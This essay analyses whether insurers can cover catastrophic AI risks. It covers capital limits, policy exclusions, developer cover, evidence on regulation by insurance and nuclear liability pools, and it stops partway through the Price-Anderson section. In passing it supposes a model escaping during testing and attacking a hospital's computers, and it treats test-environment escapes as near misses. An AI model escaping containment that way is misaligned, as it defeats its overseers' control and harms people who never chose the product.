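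The example is harsher than reality in assuming that the insurer holds capital for AI failures alone. A large reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers, can use the same capital to back policies against hurricanes and AI failures, since the two are unlikely to happen in the same year. The industry could also afford $10 billion. By Swiss Re's count, it covered $137 billion of losses from natural catastrophes in 2024.

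The hypothetical $100 billion catastrophe is much harder to insure. Its expected cost is $1 billion a year. An insurer holding capital for it alone, whose investors wanted the same 8% return, would have to charge about $8.3 billion a year, or 64% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Using the same capital to back other risks would again lower the price, but by less, because a loss that large would use up money insurers need for their other customers. Insurers also keep much of their capital in bonds and shares, whose prices might fall just as the claims arrived.

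The 99.5% standard offers little protection against rarer disasters. If the shared model had a 0.4% chance of failing each year, the insurer would face no claims in 99.6% of years, so by that test alone it would need no capital for the failure. It could meet the standard and still go bankrupt the first time the model failed. Like a developer with too few assets, such an insurer is judgment-proof, since its owners keep the premiums in good years and can lose only what they invested. Something similar happened to the American insurer AIG in 2008. One of its units had sold protection on mortgage securities, many of which lost value together when house prices fell across the country, and the US government committed about $182 billion to rescue the company. An insurer also has no financial reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim.

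### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, a Swiss insurance expert, proposed nine criteria for judging whether private companies can insure a risk. The Geneva Association (2025), a research body for the insurance industry, applied them to generative AI, but considered only risks to businesses, not wider social harms. A catastrophe caused by a frontier developer does worse than these business risks on almost every criterion.

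| Criterion | What insurers need | Businesses and generative AI, according to the Geneva Association | Catastrophe caused by a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses occur by chance | Hard to judge unless someone systematically checks the AI's output | An attacker may choose the moment, and every copy of a model has the same flaws |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could pay it | Faulty code could disrupt many services | May exceed what the whole industry could pay |
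| Average loss | Moderate | High, including fines and lost reputation | Extreme |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate the risk | Little data now, probably enough in the medium term | No past cases |
| Information | The insurer can see the risk and how careful the customer is | Insurers struggle to check how businesses manage AI | The developer knows much more than the insurer, but may also misjudge the risk |
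| Premiums | They cover costs and customers can afford them | Uncertainty raises the price, which hurts small firms most | Likely to be several times the expected loss |
| Cover limits | High enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | Far below the possible loss |
| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | Harmful or biased content may conflict with them | Cheap cover could encourage dangerous projects |
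| Law | The law allows cover and makes liability clear | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing | Courts have few precedents for AI that acts on its own |

The Geneva Association's summary identifies maximum possible loss, average loss and information as the most serious problems. Its full report gives all the worst ratings to "actuarial" criteria, the first five in the table. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists loss frequency instead of average loss, and puts the number of other criteria under strain at five in one place and six in another. The original is the better guide, and a failing grade for frequency would be hard to reconcile with its expectation that data will be sufficient in the medium term. The Geneva Association (2026) kept the same assessment when it reissued the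 report in June. It also calls the ratings subjective, so the reasons behind them matter more than the number of poor ratings.

Estimating how often losses occur may be manageable for ordinary business claims, but it is very hard for catastrophes. Suppose an insurer thinks that a developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. After ten years without a catastrophe, it should still give the higher figure a 48% chance of being right. Reducing that to 10% would take about 240 years without one, and developers replace their models every few months. The fair premium for the $100 billion catastrophe would be $1 billion a year at the higher figure and $100 million at the lower one. With the thousand independent policies, one year of claims would probably show which rate was right, because the insurer would expect ten claims at the higher rate and one at the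 lower.

The Geneva Association suggests using simulations to make up for the lack of past claims. Insurers already simulate hurricanes, drawing on what they know about how wind damages roofs, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how an AI catastrophe would unfold. Frank Schmid of the reinsurer Gen Re argues that insurers can judge an AI application by how well it performs, without understanding its inner workings. That should work for a tool that makes small, regular mistakes, though The Actuary's *Insights* warns that even everyday uses of generative AI can cause losses through interactions that nobody foresaw.

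Poor information also creates adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most insurance. Suppose half the businesses in a market have an expected loss of $50,000 a year and half have one of $150,000, and the insurer can't tell which is which. If it charges everyone $100,000, many of the safer businesses will leave, and the insurer will lose money until it raises the price towards $150,000. Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine explains in the Geneva Association's report that a customer's risk is harder to assess for AI than for hacking. Cyber insurers can often judge a customer's defences from public data, but companies use AI internally, where outsiders can see little of it. Models may also change after the insurer has priced the policy.

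A hospital and a bank use AI for such different purposes that an insurer can't easily price them as one group. But both may use the same model, and so suffer losses on the same day.

### Exclusions for businesses that use AI

Most business insurance policies do not mention AI, so they generally cover AI losses by default. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers have started to add exclusions, which are clauses that remove a kind of loss from a policy.

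The main American forms come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, which drafts the standard wording that most general liability insurers build on. In January 2026 ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Verisk's descriptions in Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, insurers can choose from three forms:

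- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work.

The forms may cause disputes about what counts as generative AI. Insurers fear losses like Lyons's example, in which a miscalibrated AI vision system passes an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. But form CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a trained system able to create content or responses, and it's unclear whether that includes a camera that only accepts or rejects parts. An insurer that excludes generative AI could therefore still have to pay claims on the whole run.

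In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites an April report by The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

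Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers were still deciding what to do, and that nobody would know how widely they were using the exclusions until policies came up for renewal. CSIS is therefore premature in calling insurance the most important de facto regulator of American AI use. The filings are good evidence that insurers are worried, but they don't show how many businesses have lost cover.

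Businesses do seem to want that cover. In early 2025 the Geneva Association surveyed 600 business customers in the six largest insurance markets. Over 90% said they needed insurance for losses from generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay higher premiums for it. A survey answer doesn't commit anyone to buying, though, and some respondents might change their minds when they saw the price.

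An exclusion in a hospital's policy doesn't reduce what an AI developer owes. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, injured patients can still sue the developer as well as the hospital. Without coverage, the hospital must pay any damages itself, so it might use AI less or ask the developer to promise compensation. The exclusion protects the insurer from the $10 billion loss in the example, in which one failure triggers a thousand policies.

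### Policies written for AI

Other insurers sell AI cover openly. Trout, who works for one of the start-ups, describes specialist insurers and new companies competing to fill the gaps. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, tests how often a customer's AI system makes errors and sets the premium accordingly. Its policy can pay for financial losses even if no one sues. Armilla, backed by two Lloyd's of London syndicates, covers legal costs and damages when a model performs worse than it should. In China, the insurer PICC is testing a policy for customers whose AI infringes copyright or damages someone's reputation. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, according to CSIS.

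These policies cover the losses that insurers can estimate best, such as mistakes, copyright claims and breaches of regulations. According to CSIS, the most an insurer will pay under one policy is $25 million to $50 million per customer. That could cover a serious lawsuit against a medium-sized business, but even $50 million is only 5% of the $1 billion in property damage that counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53, and 0.05% of the $100 billion catastrophe.

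Large companies can get around low limits by buying layers of insurance from several insurers, with each layer paying only after the one below it runs out. At $50 million a layer, a company needs six layers for $300 million of coverage. The developer with $20 billion would need 1,600 layers to cover the other $80 billion.

### Cover for the developers

OpenAI's insurance is reportedly limited to about $300 million, according to CSIS. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower, but everyone the reporters spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might need against several multibillion-dollar claims. Even $300 million is only 0.3% of the $100 billion catastrophe. It is also far below the roughly $20 billion that commercial insurers might, at most, be able to cover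 for one company, so the industry's total funds can't be the only obstacle.

Kevin Kalinich, who leads the cyber risk business at the insurance broker Aon, said that insurers "don't yet have enough capacity for [model] providers". His main concern was a developer's mistake that becomes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". An Aon executive told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI agent's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once.

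An insurer can cap what it pays one company by writing a limit into the policy, but it can't be sure how many policies a single AI failure will trigger. The total also depends on the size of each loss. Ten thousand losses would cost $400 million at $40,000 each, but $100 billion at $10 million each. An insurer worried about earthquakes can map the buildings it covers and avoid having too many in one city. CSIS notes that insurers can't see which AI models their customers use, so they can't draw a similar map for AI.

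Developers' insurance has already fallen short in an ordinary legal dispute, where the losses were far smaller than a catastrophe would cause. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and the news site Semafor reported that some of the money would come from the company's own funds. OpenAI's reported $300 million in coverage would have paid for a fifth of a settlement that size.

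According to the economics site EconoFact, some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money for future claims, which is known as self-insurance. The name is misleading because the company bears the whole loss itself. It may pay claims faster and save on premiums, but it can't pay more than it has.

Self-insurance has the advantage of avoiding the moral hazard that badly priced insurance can create, because a developer that pays claims itself bears the whole loss up to the limit of its assets. A lack of cover therefore need not make it less careful about a disaster it could afford, though insurers might have made it more careful.

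### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it must give investors before selling shares to the public, on October 26. In it, Anthropic warns that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic also says its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026).

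In the same filing, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Companies selling shares usually list every serious risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue, so this warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The statement about insurance is more credible, because Anthropic knows what its policies cover and has a commercial reason to reassure investors.

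Anthropic's promises to cover other parties' losses could widen the gap. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the filing discloses such promises, called indemnities, with no maximum. If Anthropic's insurance has a limit, the company must pay any indemnified losses above it. CSIS, by contrast, says developers limit what they owe customers, which leaves businesses that use AI with the remaining risk. Both can be true if a developer limits most claims but makes a few exceptions.

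Anthropic can't rely on past profits to pay that difference. EconoTimes reports a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. After a large disaster, the company would have to use money it had already raised from investors, or raise more when doing so would be especially hard.

### The comparison with cyber insurance

Insurers have struggled to cover new technology before. The first cyber policies, sold in the late 1990s, covered only a narrow range of losses and had very low limits, as Paul Lloyd of the insurer AIA recalls in the Geneva Association's report. Insurers later raised premiums, narrowed their terms and learned to use data on attacks. Semafor treats this history as a guide to how AI insurance might develop. The Geneva Association expects insurers to cover more AI risks as they gain experience, and urges them to start with pilot products instead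 of waiting for perfect data.

Insurers seem likely to learn to cover everyday AI losses, which will produce plenty of claims to study. This may take a while, since CSIS estimates that the cyber insurance market needed about 20 years to mature. But cyber insurers still haven't learned to cover extreme losses as well as everyday ones. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the failure cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that. Insurers coped with losses that hit so many customers at once partly because the customers bore most of them.

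Some insurers have withdrawn cover for the largest cyberattacks. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude government-backed attacks that seriously impair another country's ability to function. Cyber insurance was about 25 years old by then, and insurers had far more claims to learn from than AI insurers have now.

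## Whether insurers make their customers safer

An insurer saves money when its customers avoid accidents, so it has a reason to inspect their work, charge careful customers less and turn reckless ones away. Regulation by insurance is the idea that this pressure can reduce harm, much as government rules do. But being insured can also make customers more careless, a problem called moral hazard. Insurance makes a company safer only if the insurer's pressure outweighs this effect.

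### The tools insurers use

*Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2012) lists seven ways insurers influence their customers, including pricing, choosing whom to cover, researching safety, and dealing with government regulators.

The most basic way insurers can make customers safer is to charge premiums that depend on each customer's own risk. *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a Cato Institute essay by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, gives the example of Lojack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars and also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars. A driver has no reason to pay to protect other people's cars, but an insurer that covers many of them does, and insurers often took 20% off the premium for drivers who installed Lojack.

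A deductible is the part of a loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2016) criticises policies that cover small American towns for police misconduct without a deductible. A town that pays none of the loss itself has less reason to train and discipline its officers.

Insurers can also inspect a customer and make cover conditional on what they find. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to see how a landfill is built. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist credit Benjamin Franklin with ending Philadelphia's fire crisis through insurance that rewarded safer buildings. This overstates the role of insurance, since Franklin also organised a volunteer fire brigade. All three have a commercial interest in the comparison, since Dattani and Kvist founded the AI insurer that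 Trout works for.

Some insurers pay for research. The American car insurance industry funds an institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes the results. Trout explains that such research can make losses smaller and steadier, and that steadier losses let an insurer hold less capital.

Insurers have no financial reason to use these tools against harm for which nobody could successfully sue the customer, because they wouldn't have to pay for it. People also can't insure themselves against the consequences of their own deliberate attacks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout's main article on the subject, says that "Insurers will never replace the police." An insurer can't influence a terrorist who uses an AI model to design a weapon, though it might influence the developer whose safeguards failed.

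### How different policies would change the developer's choice

The developer in the earlier example has $20 billion in assets, and its $300 million precaution would halve a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The table shows what the precaution would save the developer each year under strict liability, assuming a risk-based premium equals the claims the insurer expects to pay.

| Cover | Premium depends on | Saving in premium | Saving in the developer's own expected losses | Total | Does the developer buy the precaution? |
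|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $100 million | $100 million | No |
| $2 billion | Risk | $10 million | $100 million | $110 million | No |
| $2 billion | Revenue | Nothing | $100 million | $100 million | No |
| Full | Risk | $500 million | Nothing | $500 million | Yes |
| Full | Revenue | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | No |

The developer will spend the $300 million on the precaution only if its insurance covers the full loss and the premium reflects the risk. With a policy limit of $2 billion, the insurer expects to pay $20 million a year without the precaution and $10 million with it, so it can't offer a discount of more than $10 million, however well it understands the risk.

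Full cover at a premium based on revenue would be worse than no insurance, because the developer would no longer fear losing its own $20 billion. The $2 billion policy would not remove that fear, since a catastrophe would still ruin the developer, but it could make the developer careless about accidents costing less than $2 billion.

If premiums track risk, the developer needs at least $40 billion of cover before the precaution pays for itself. Commercial insurers might be able to cover at most about $20 billion for one company. That much cover would still raise the amount the developer is willing to spend on the precaution from $100 million under liability alone to $200 million, though this is less than the precaution costs.

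Adding a deductible to the full-cover policy wouldn't make up for pricing it by revenue. With a $20 billion deductible, the developer's own assets would be at risk again, and the precaution would be worth $100 million to it, the same as with no insurance. A higher deductible wouldn't increase that value, because the developer couldn't pay it.

### The case for relying on insurers

*Outsourcing regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) makes the best-known case for regulation by insurance. It argues that insurance can make customers more careful, because an insurer often knows better than its customer which precautions work. Economists usually treat insurance as a cause of carelessness. In the paper's comparison, a court sees only the evidence that the two sides choose to present, and an agency inspects a small sample of what it regulates. Neither loses money when it misjudges a risk, whereas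 an insurer loses money if it sets a premium too low and loses customers if it sets one too high.

Insurers can also be more flexible. A safety rule usually applies to every company, even those for which it wastes money. An insurer can offer a discount for a precaution and let each customer decide whether the discount is worth the expense. Negligence law requires only that companies take reasonable care, and insurers turn that requirement into specific instructions.

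Speed may matter more for AI. Most business policies last a year, so an insurer can change its conditions at every renewal, while OSHA took almost eight years on average to issue a workplace standard.

Insurance could also correct a developer's overconfidence. Suppose the developer puts its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe at 0.1%, when it is really 1%. An insurer that knows the true figure, and covers the whole loss, would still offer a discount of $500 million for the precaution, and the developer would take it. But the developer wouldn't choose to buy this policy, because it would think a fair premium was $100 million and the insurer would be asking for $1 billion.

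Trout thinks insurers are less prone to this error because estimating rare losses is their business. Some appear to have learned to charge more when a risk is very uncertain, since the insurer that wins a customer with the lowest price is often the one that has underestimated the danger. Trout's view is plausible for insurers as a group, but by the same reasoning, the most optimistic insurer may end up covering the most dangerous developer.

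An insurer might pay for research that no developer would fund alone. In the example of the $1 billion research programme that would save each of five developers $300 million, one insurer covering all five would save $1.5 billion in claims and could fund the whole programme. If five insurers covered one developer each, each would save only $300 million, too little to justify funding the programme alone, and competition might force them to pass on the savings when the policies came up for renewal. Trout concedes that the cooperation seen among car insurers is the exception.

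Ben-Shahar and Logue don't claim that insurers always do better than governments, and they write that "the profit motive is not a panacea". Their strongest examples are cars, houses, consumer products and workplaces, where accidents are frequent and insurers have decades of claims to study. They cite evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers tied premiums to an employer's injury record, especially at larger companies. Insurers have no comparable record of catastrophes for a frontier developer.

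### The case against

Insurance law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are among the leading critics of what they call the "regulation thesis". As Trout summarizes the criticism, insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate, and encouraged companies to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

The more basic objection is that insurance gives companies less reason to be careful, and most of the tools only limit that effect. A deductible restores part of the lost incentive, as the $20 billion deductible did for the developer. Even if a well-designed policy makes a company more careful than a badly designed one would, the company may still be less careful than it would be without insurance. To show that insurance prevents harm, its defenders need to compare insured companies with uninsured ones.

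This objection is right about deductibles, but it is weaker for a company that can't pay for the harm it might cause. If insurance covers all of that harm and the premium depends on the risk, the precaution is worth five times as much to the developer as it would be without insurance. This requires the insurer to assess the risk accurately and charge for nearly all of it.

*The Dark Side of Insurance* suggests that insurers as a group might also lobby to keep risk high, because nobody would need insurance in a world without accidents. If an insurer earned 10% on top of a fair premium, the precaution in the example would cut its yearly profit from $100 million to $50 million. Competition should stop a single insurer from acting on this incentive, since a rival could offer the lower premium and take the customer, but it wouldn't stop insurers from jointly opposing a safety law. In at least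 one large case, though, insurers did the opposite. American car insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags, which reduced the injuries they were paid to cover.

Underwriters, the employees who decide whom to cover and at what price, may also care more about this year's sales than about a disaster that might come in 20 years. Trout accepts that they can gain by selling policies now and leaving the claims to their successors, but thinks the rules on insurers' capital limit this fairly well. Europe's 99.5% standard doesn't limit it for an AI catastrophe with less than a 0.5% chance of happening in a year.

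### Fuel tanks in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana

The best evidence that premiums can change behaviour comes from petrol stations. In the late 1980s, the US government required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay to clean up a leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund that covered the cost. Owners typically paid about $100 a year for each tank, whether it was new fibreglass or rusting steel.

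By the mid-1990s, the state funds that paid to clean up leaking fuel tanks in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and station owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this difference to test whether private premiums reduced leaks. Its data covered about 236,000 tanks and every reported leak in three states from 1990 to 2003.

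The private insurers priced risk in detail. On one large insurer's 2004 price list, the basic annual premium started at $185 for a new double-walled tank and was $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost $2,600 to $3,000 more to buy than a basic one but saved over $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value. An earlier leak raised the premium by 10% to 20%, and one insurer refused to cover a typical bare-steel system from 1975.

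| State | Yearly leaks per 100 stations, 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall | Percentage fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules were forcing owners to replace or upgrade old tanks. But they fell by 1.53 more per 100 stations in Michigan than in Illinois. Yin and colleagues calculate that the extra decline amounted to more than 3,000 avoided leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

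The figure depends on the comparison used, because Michigan started with more leaks and had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50 per 100 stations. The actual rate was 0.94 lower, which is still a large effect, equal to about 2,000 leaks prevented and $250 million saved. Owners with private insurance might have hidden more leaks, but a concealed leak could cost $11,000 a day in penalties and make the site almost impossible to sell.

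Michigan's stations didn't close faster than those in Illinois, so the improvement came from better equipment and maintenance, or from a change in which stations closed. Either way, the improvement is good evidence that risk-based premiums make companies safer than flat fees do. It doesn't allow a comparison between insured and uninsured companies, because every owner in all three states had some form of cover.

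Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, compare insurance with fines and safety rules. They argue that small stations can escape fines by going bankrupt and ignore safety rules because regulators can't inspect them all. A regulator can check much more easily that a station has an insurance certificate than that it maintains its tanks, though the certificate is only useful if the insurer has looked at the tanks. They report that insurance lowered toxic releases.

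Fuel tanks are unusually well suited to insurance, and frontier AI models share almost none of the features that make them so. Rust causes most leaks, engineers understand it, and an insurer can learn most of what it needs from a tank's age and material. Leaks were also common, with roughly 1,700 a year in Michigan alone before the change.

### Why cyber insurance disappointed

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to make the market grow. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) recounts that officials and companies hoped insurers would use their claims data to find out which defences worked and offer discounts for them. The paper concludes that the market grew but did little to make computers more secure.

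Part of the trouble was missing data. A 2002 California law, which other states copied, made companies tell residents when someone had stolen their personal information, so insurers could study those breaches. But companies had no general duty to report ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) or spying, and mostly did not report them. Data also went out of date as attackers changed tactics. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

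Insurers also struggled to judge how secure a customer was. Most relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it was switched off on some old accounts. Proper technical inspections cost money and annoyed customers, who could go to a less demanding insurer. Most insurers therefore based premiums on revenue and industry. Like the developer in the example whose premium depends on revenue, a company that improved its security got little or no discount.

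Lawyers often prevented insurers from using claims to learn which defences worked. Insurers supply lawyers to manage the investigation after an attack. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, because people suing the company might obtain the report. The insurer then limits what its customer has to pay for the attack but learns less about preventing the next one. In Trout's view, liability that doesn't depend on fault would reduce this problem, since victims would no longer need evidence of carelessness. Some of the problem would remain, because lawyers would still argue about what caused the harm.

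Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives insurers more credit, saying that their nervousness about cyberattacks in the 2010s helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Both accounts could be right, because an insurer can insist on one well-known precaution without being able to judge a customer's overall security. Software companies and regulators were also recommending multi-factor authentication.

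Some AI customers may have equally obvious weaknesses. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM survey in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper controls on access to their AI systems. An insurer could ask for such controls now. But the 97% figure doesn't show how much they would help without a comparable figure for companies that had no breach.

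Schwarcz and Wolff make a strong case that cyber insurers priced risk badly. Their evidence that insurance didn't make companies safer is weaker, because they have no comparison group like Illinois. Cyber insurance resembled the state fuel funds in that its price hardly depended on how careful the customer was. If AI insurance is priced the same way, the Michigan result is a reason to expect little improvement in safety.

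### Dangers that insurers knew about and dangers they missed

Trout's case studies include pandemics as well as cyberattacks. Insurers must have foreseen the risk of a pandemic. The SARS outbreak of 2003 emptied hotels in Asia, and the hotel group Mandarin Oriental reportedly collected about $16 million from its insurers. In 2006 ISO, which later wrote the AI exclusions, introduced an exclusion for losses caused by viruses. When Covid arrived in 2020, 83% of American business interruption policies had such an exclusion, according to the association of state insurance regulators.

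Some insurers did offer pandemic cover. The Wimbledon tennis tournament had bought it for years, and received more than £100 million after cancelling in 2020. In 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re and the broker Marsh launched a policy for businesses, based on a computer model of epidemics, but hardly anyone bought it. Insurers could evidently price a rare disaster that scientists understood fairly well. Most customers ignored the danger until it was too late, as an overconfident AI developer might.

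Pandemic cover shows little about whether insurance encourages prevention, because a hotel can't stop a pandemic, however large a discount its insurer offers. A developer can make its own models safer, so insurance could do more good there. But AI risk may be harder for an insurer to assess, because a catastrophe might come from an ability it didn't know the model had, whereas epidemiologists have studied how viruses behave for a century.

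Asbestos shows that insurers may notice a danger early and still do little to make people safer. A US government report in 1918 recorded that American and Canadian life insurers generally refused to cover asbestos workers because the work seemed to damage their health. Refusing protected the insurers from losses but did not make the work safer. OSHA didn't set its first asbestos limit until 1971, more than 50 years later. The insurers that covered asbestos manufacturers against lawsuits missed the danger almost completely. They went on selling policies for decades and later paid out tens of billions of dollars.

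When insurers refuse to cover a risk, they warn others about it, but someone still has to act on the warning. The 2026 exclusions for AI, which CSIS calls "regulating by withdrawal", may deter some businesses from using AI, but developers learn nothing from them about how to make it safer.

### Schwarcz and Wolff against Trout

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat the history of cyber insurance. AI incidents often go unreported, few insurers employ people who can assess a model, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. They therefore want the government to require reports, audits and tests in advance. But Trout thinks insurance could considerably reduce the risk of AI catastrophes. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, which is a reason to read the argument carefully, although according to the article the company didn't fund the research.

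Trout disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff less than it first appears. Schwarcz and Wolff describe an ordinary, voluntary insurance market, and Trout doesn't expect such a market to make frontier developers safer either, unless governments intervene.

The main disagreement is about catastrophes. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers know least about these risks, while Trout thinks insurers could help most with them, at least when the victims aren't the developer's customers. If a chatbot gives bad advice, customers leave, so the developer has a reason to fix it even without insurance. If a model escapes during a test and attacks a hospital's computers, the victims never chose the product, so they can't punish the developer by switching to another. Both points are persuasive, which is discouraging because insurers would then have the least information about the risks where their help would be most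 valuable.

One reply to Schwarcz and Wolff is that even a crude premium can reduce harm by discouraging dangerous projects. Trout observes that insurers can judge how much risky work a company does more easily than how carefully it works. The developer with $20 billion would go ahead with a project that earned $300 million a year and did $1 billion in expected harm. It would drop the project if it had to pay a flat $1 billion a year to insure it, even though the premium would give it no reason to take the precaution.

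The evidence that insurers make their customers safer is mixed. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's research on oil and gas drilling in Texas, which found that small companies produced less and polluted less after the state tightened its requirement for financial cover. But in Michigan, insurance that cost $1,000 to $3,000 a year more than the state fund didn't drive more gas stations out of business. A premium has to be large relative to a company's profit to make it cut back or close, and insurers charge premiums only to companies that buy cover.

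The premium must also depend on the dangerous activity. If the insurer charged 2% of revenue, the project would add only $6 million to the developer's premium, and the developer would still go ahead. An unreleased model used only for research might bring in no revenue and so add nothing to the premium, though it might be the company's most dangerous model. A charge based on computing power would fit the risk somewhat better, at least until more efficient training made it out of date.

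Another reply is that government regulators don't know which safeguards work either. Schwarcz and Wolff concede this, but answer that a government can at least require companies to report what happens. This is an advantage over insurers, which can't demand information from companies that aren't their customers. But governments don't always use this power quickly. Congress didn't pass a general law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting, and the duties were due to begin only in 2026. Better reporting would also help insurers set more accurate premiums, so it is worth having whichever side is right.

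### What would settle the disagreement

Researchers could start by comparing the premiums that two developers of similar size pay for the same cover. If the one with much stronger security paid much less, Schwarcz and Wolff's prediction would be wrong. Almost equal premiums would make Trout's hopes look weak, even if the insurer advertised many inspections.

A discount is useful only if it rewards safeguards that work. To learn which ones do, insurers would have to record which safeguards each customer had in place when something went wrong, and share those records with outside researchers. Lawyers have discouraged cyber insurers from keeping this information, so a law might need to stop victims from using it in court.

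The best test would follow the fuel tank research and compare similar companies before and after only some of them had to buy risk-priced cover. It should also include a group without insurance, which that research lacked. Near misses, such as a model getting out of a test environment without hurting anyone, would be a more practical measure than catastrophes, which are too rare. All the companies would have to report near misses in the same way.

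Even with data on near misses, researchers might need years to tell whether insurance makes AI developers safer. Suppose ten developers have 50 near misses a year between them, and insurance cuts that to 40. Chance alone would often produce a difference of ten from one year to the next, so researchers would need about four years of data from before the change and four from after it. Developers would have replaced their models many times by then. Researchers could get results sooner by studying businesses that use AI, because there are thousands of them, but an insurer that makes a hospital use a chatbot more carefully may still not know how to make the next frontier model safe.

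## Compulsory cover, industry pools and state backstops

When insurers have refused to cover a possible disaster, governments have sometimes required companies to buy cover, made a whole industry share one member's losses, and promised public money for losses above that. American nuclear power is the oldest large example, and most plans for insuring extreme AI risk borrow from it.

### The Price-Anderson Act, layer by layer

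In the 1950s, US utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers wouldn't sell them enough. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Lawmakers wanted to guarantee money for victims and remove a barrier to private investment, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald et al., 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The act makes the reactor's owner responsible for all damage to the public, up to a cap. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must give up most legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

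The table uses 2025 figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it provides for one accident | When they pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A pool of insurers | $500 million per site | Owners pay premiums every year, averaging $1.1 million for a site with one reactor |
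| Industry payments | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | $15.0 billion ($158 million per reactor) | Only after an accident |
| Surcharge | The same owners | About $750 million (5% more) | If claims exceed the first two layers |
| Anything above $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress chooses | No set amount | After Congress acts |

No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor into the second layer, so collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years. The government originally promised $500 million of its own on top of the private insurance. Starting in 1975, Congress replaced that promise with the payments from other owners, so the government's share shrank as the industry grew.

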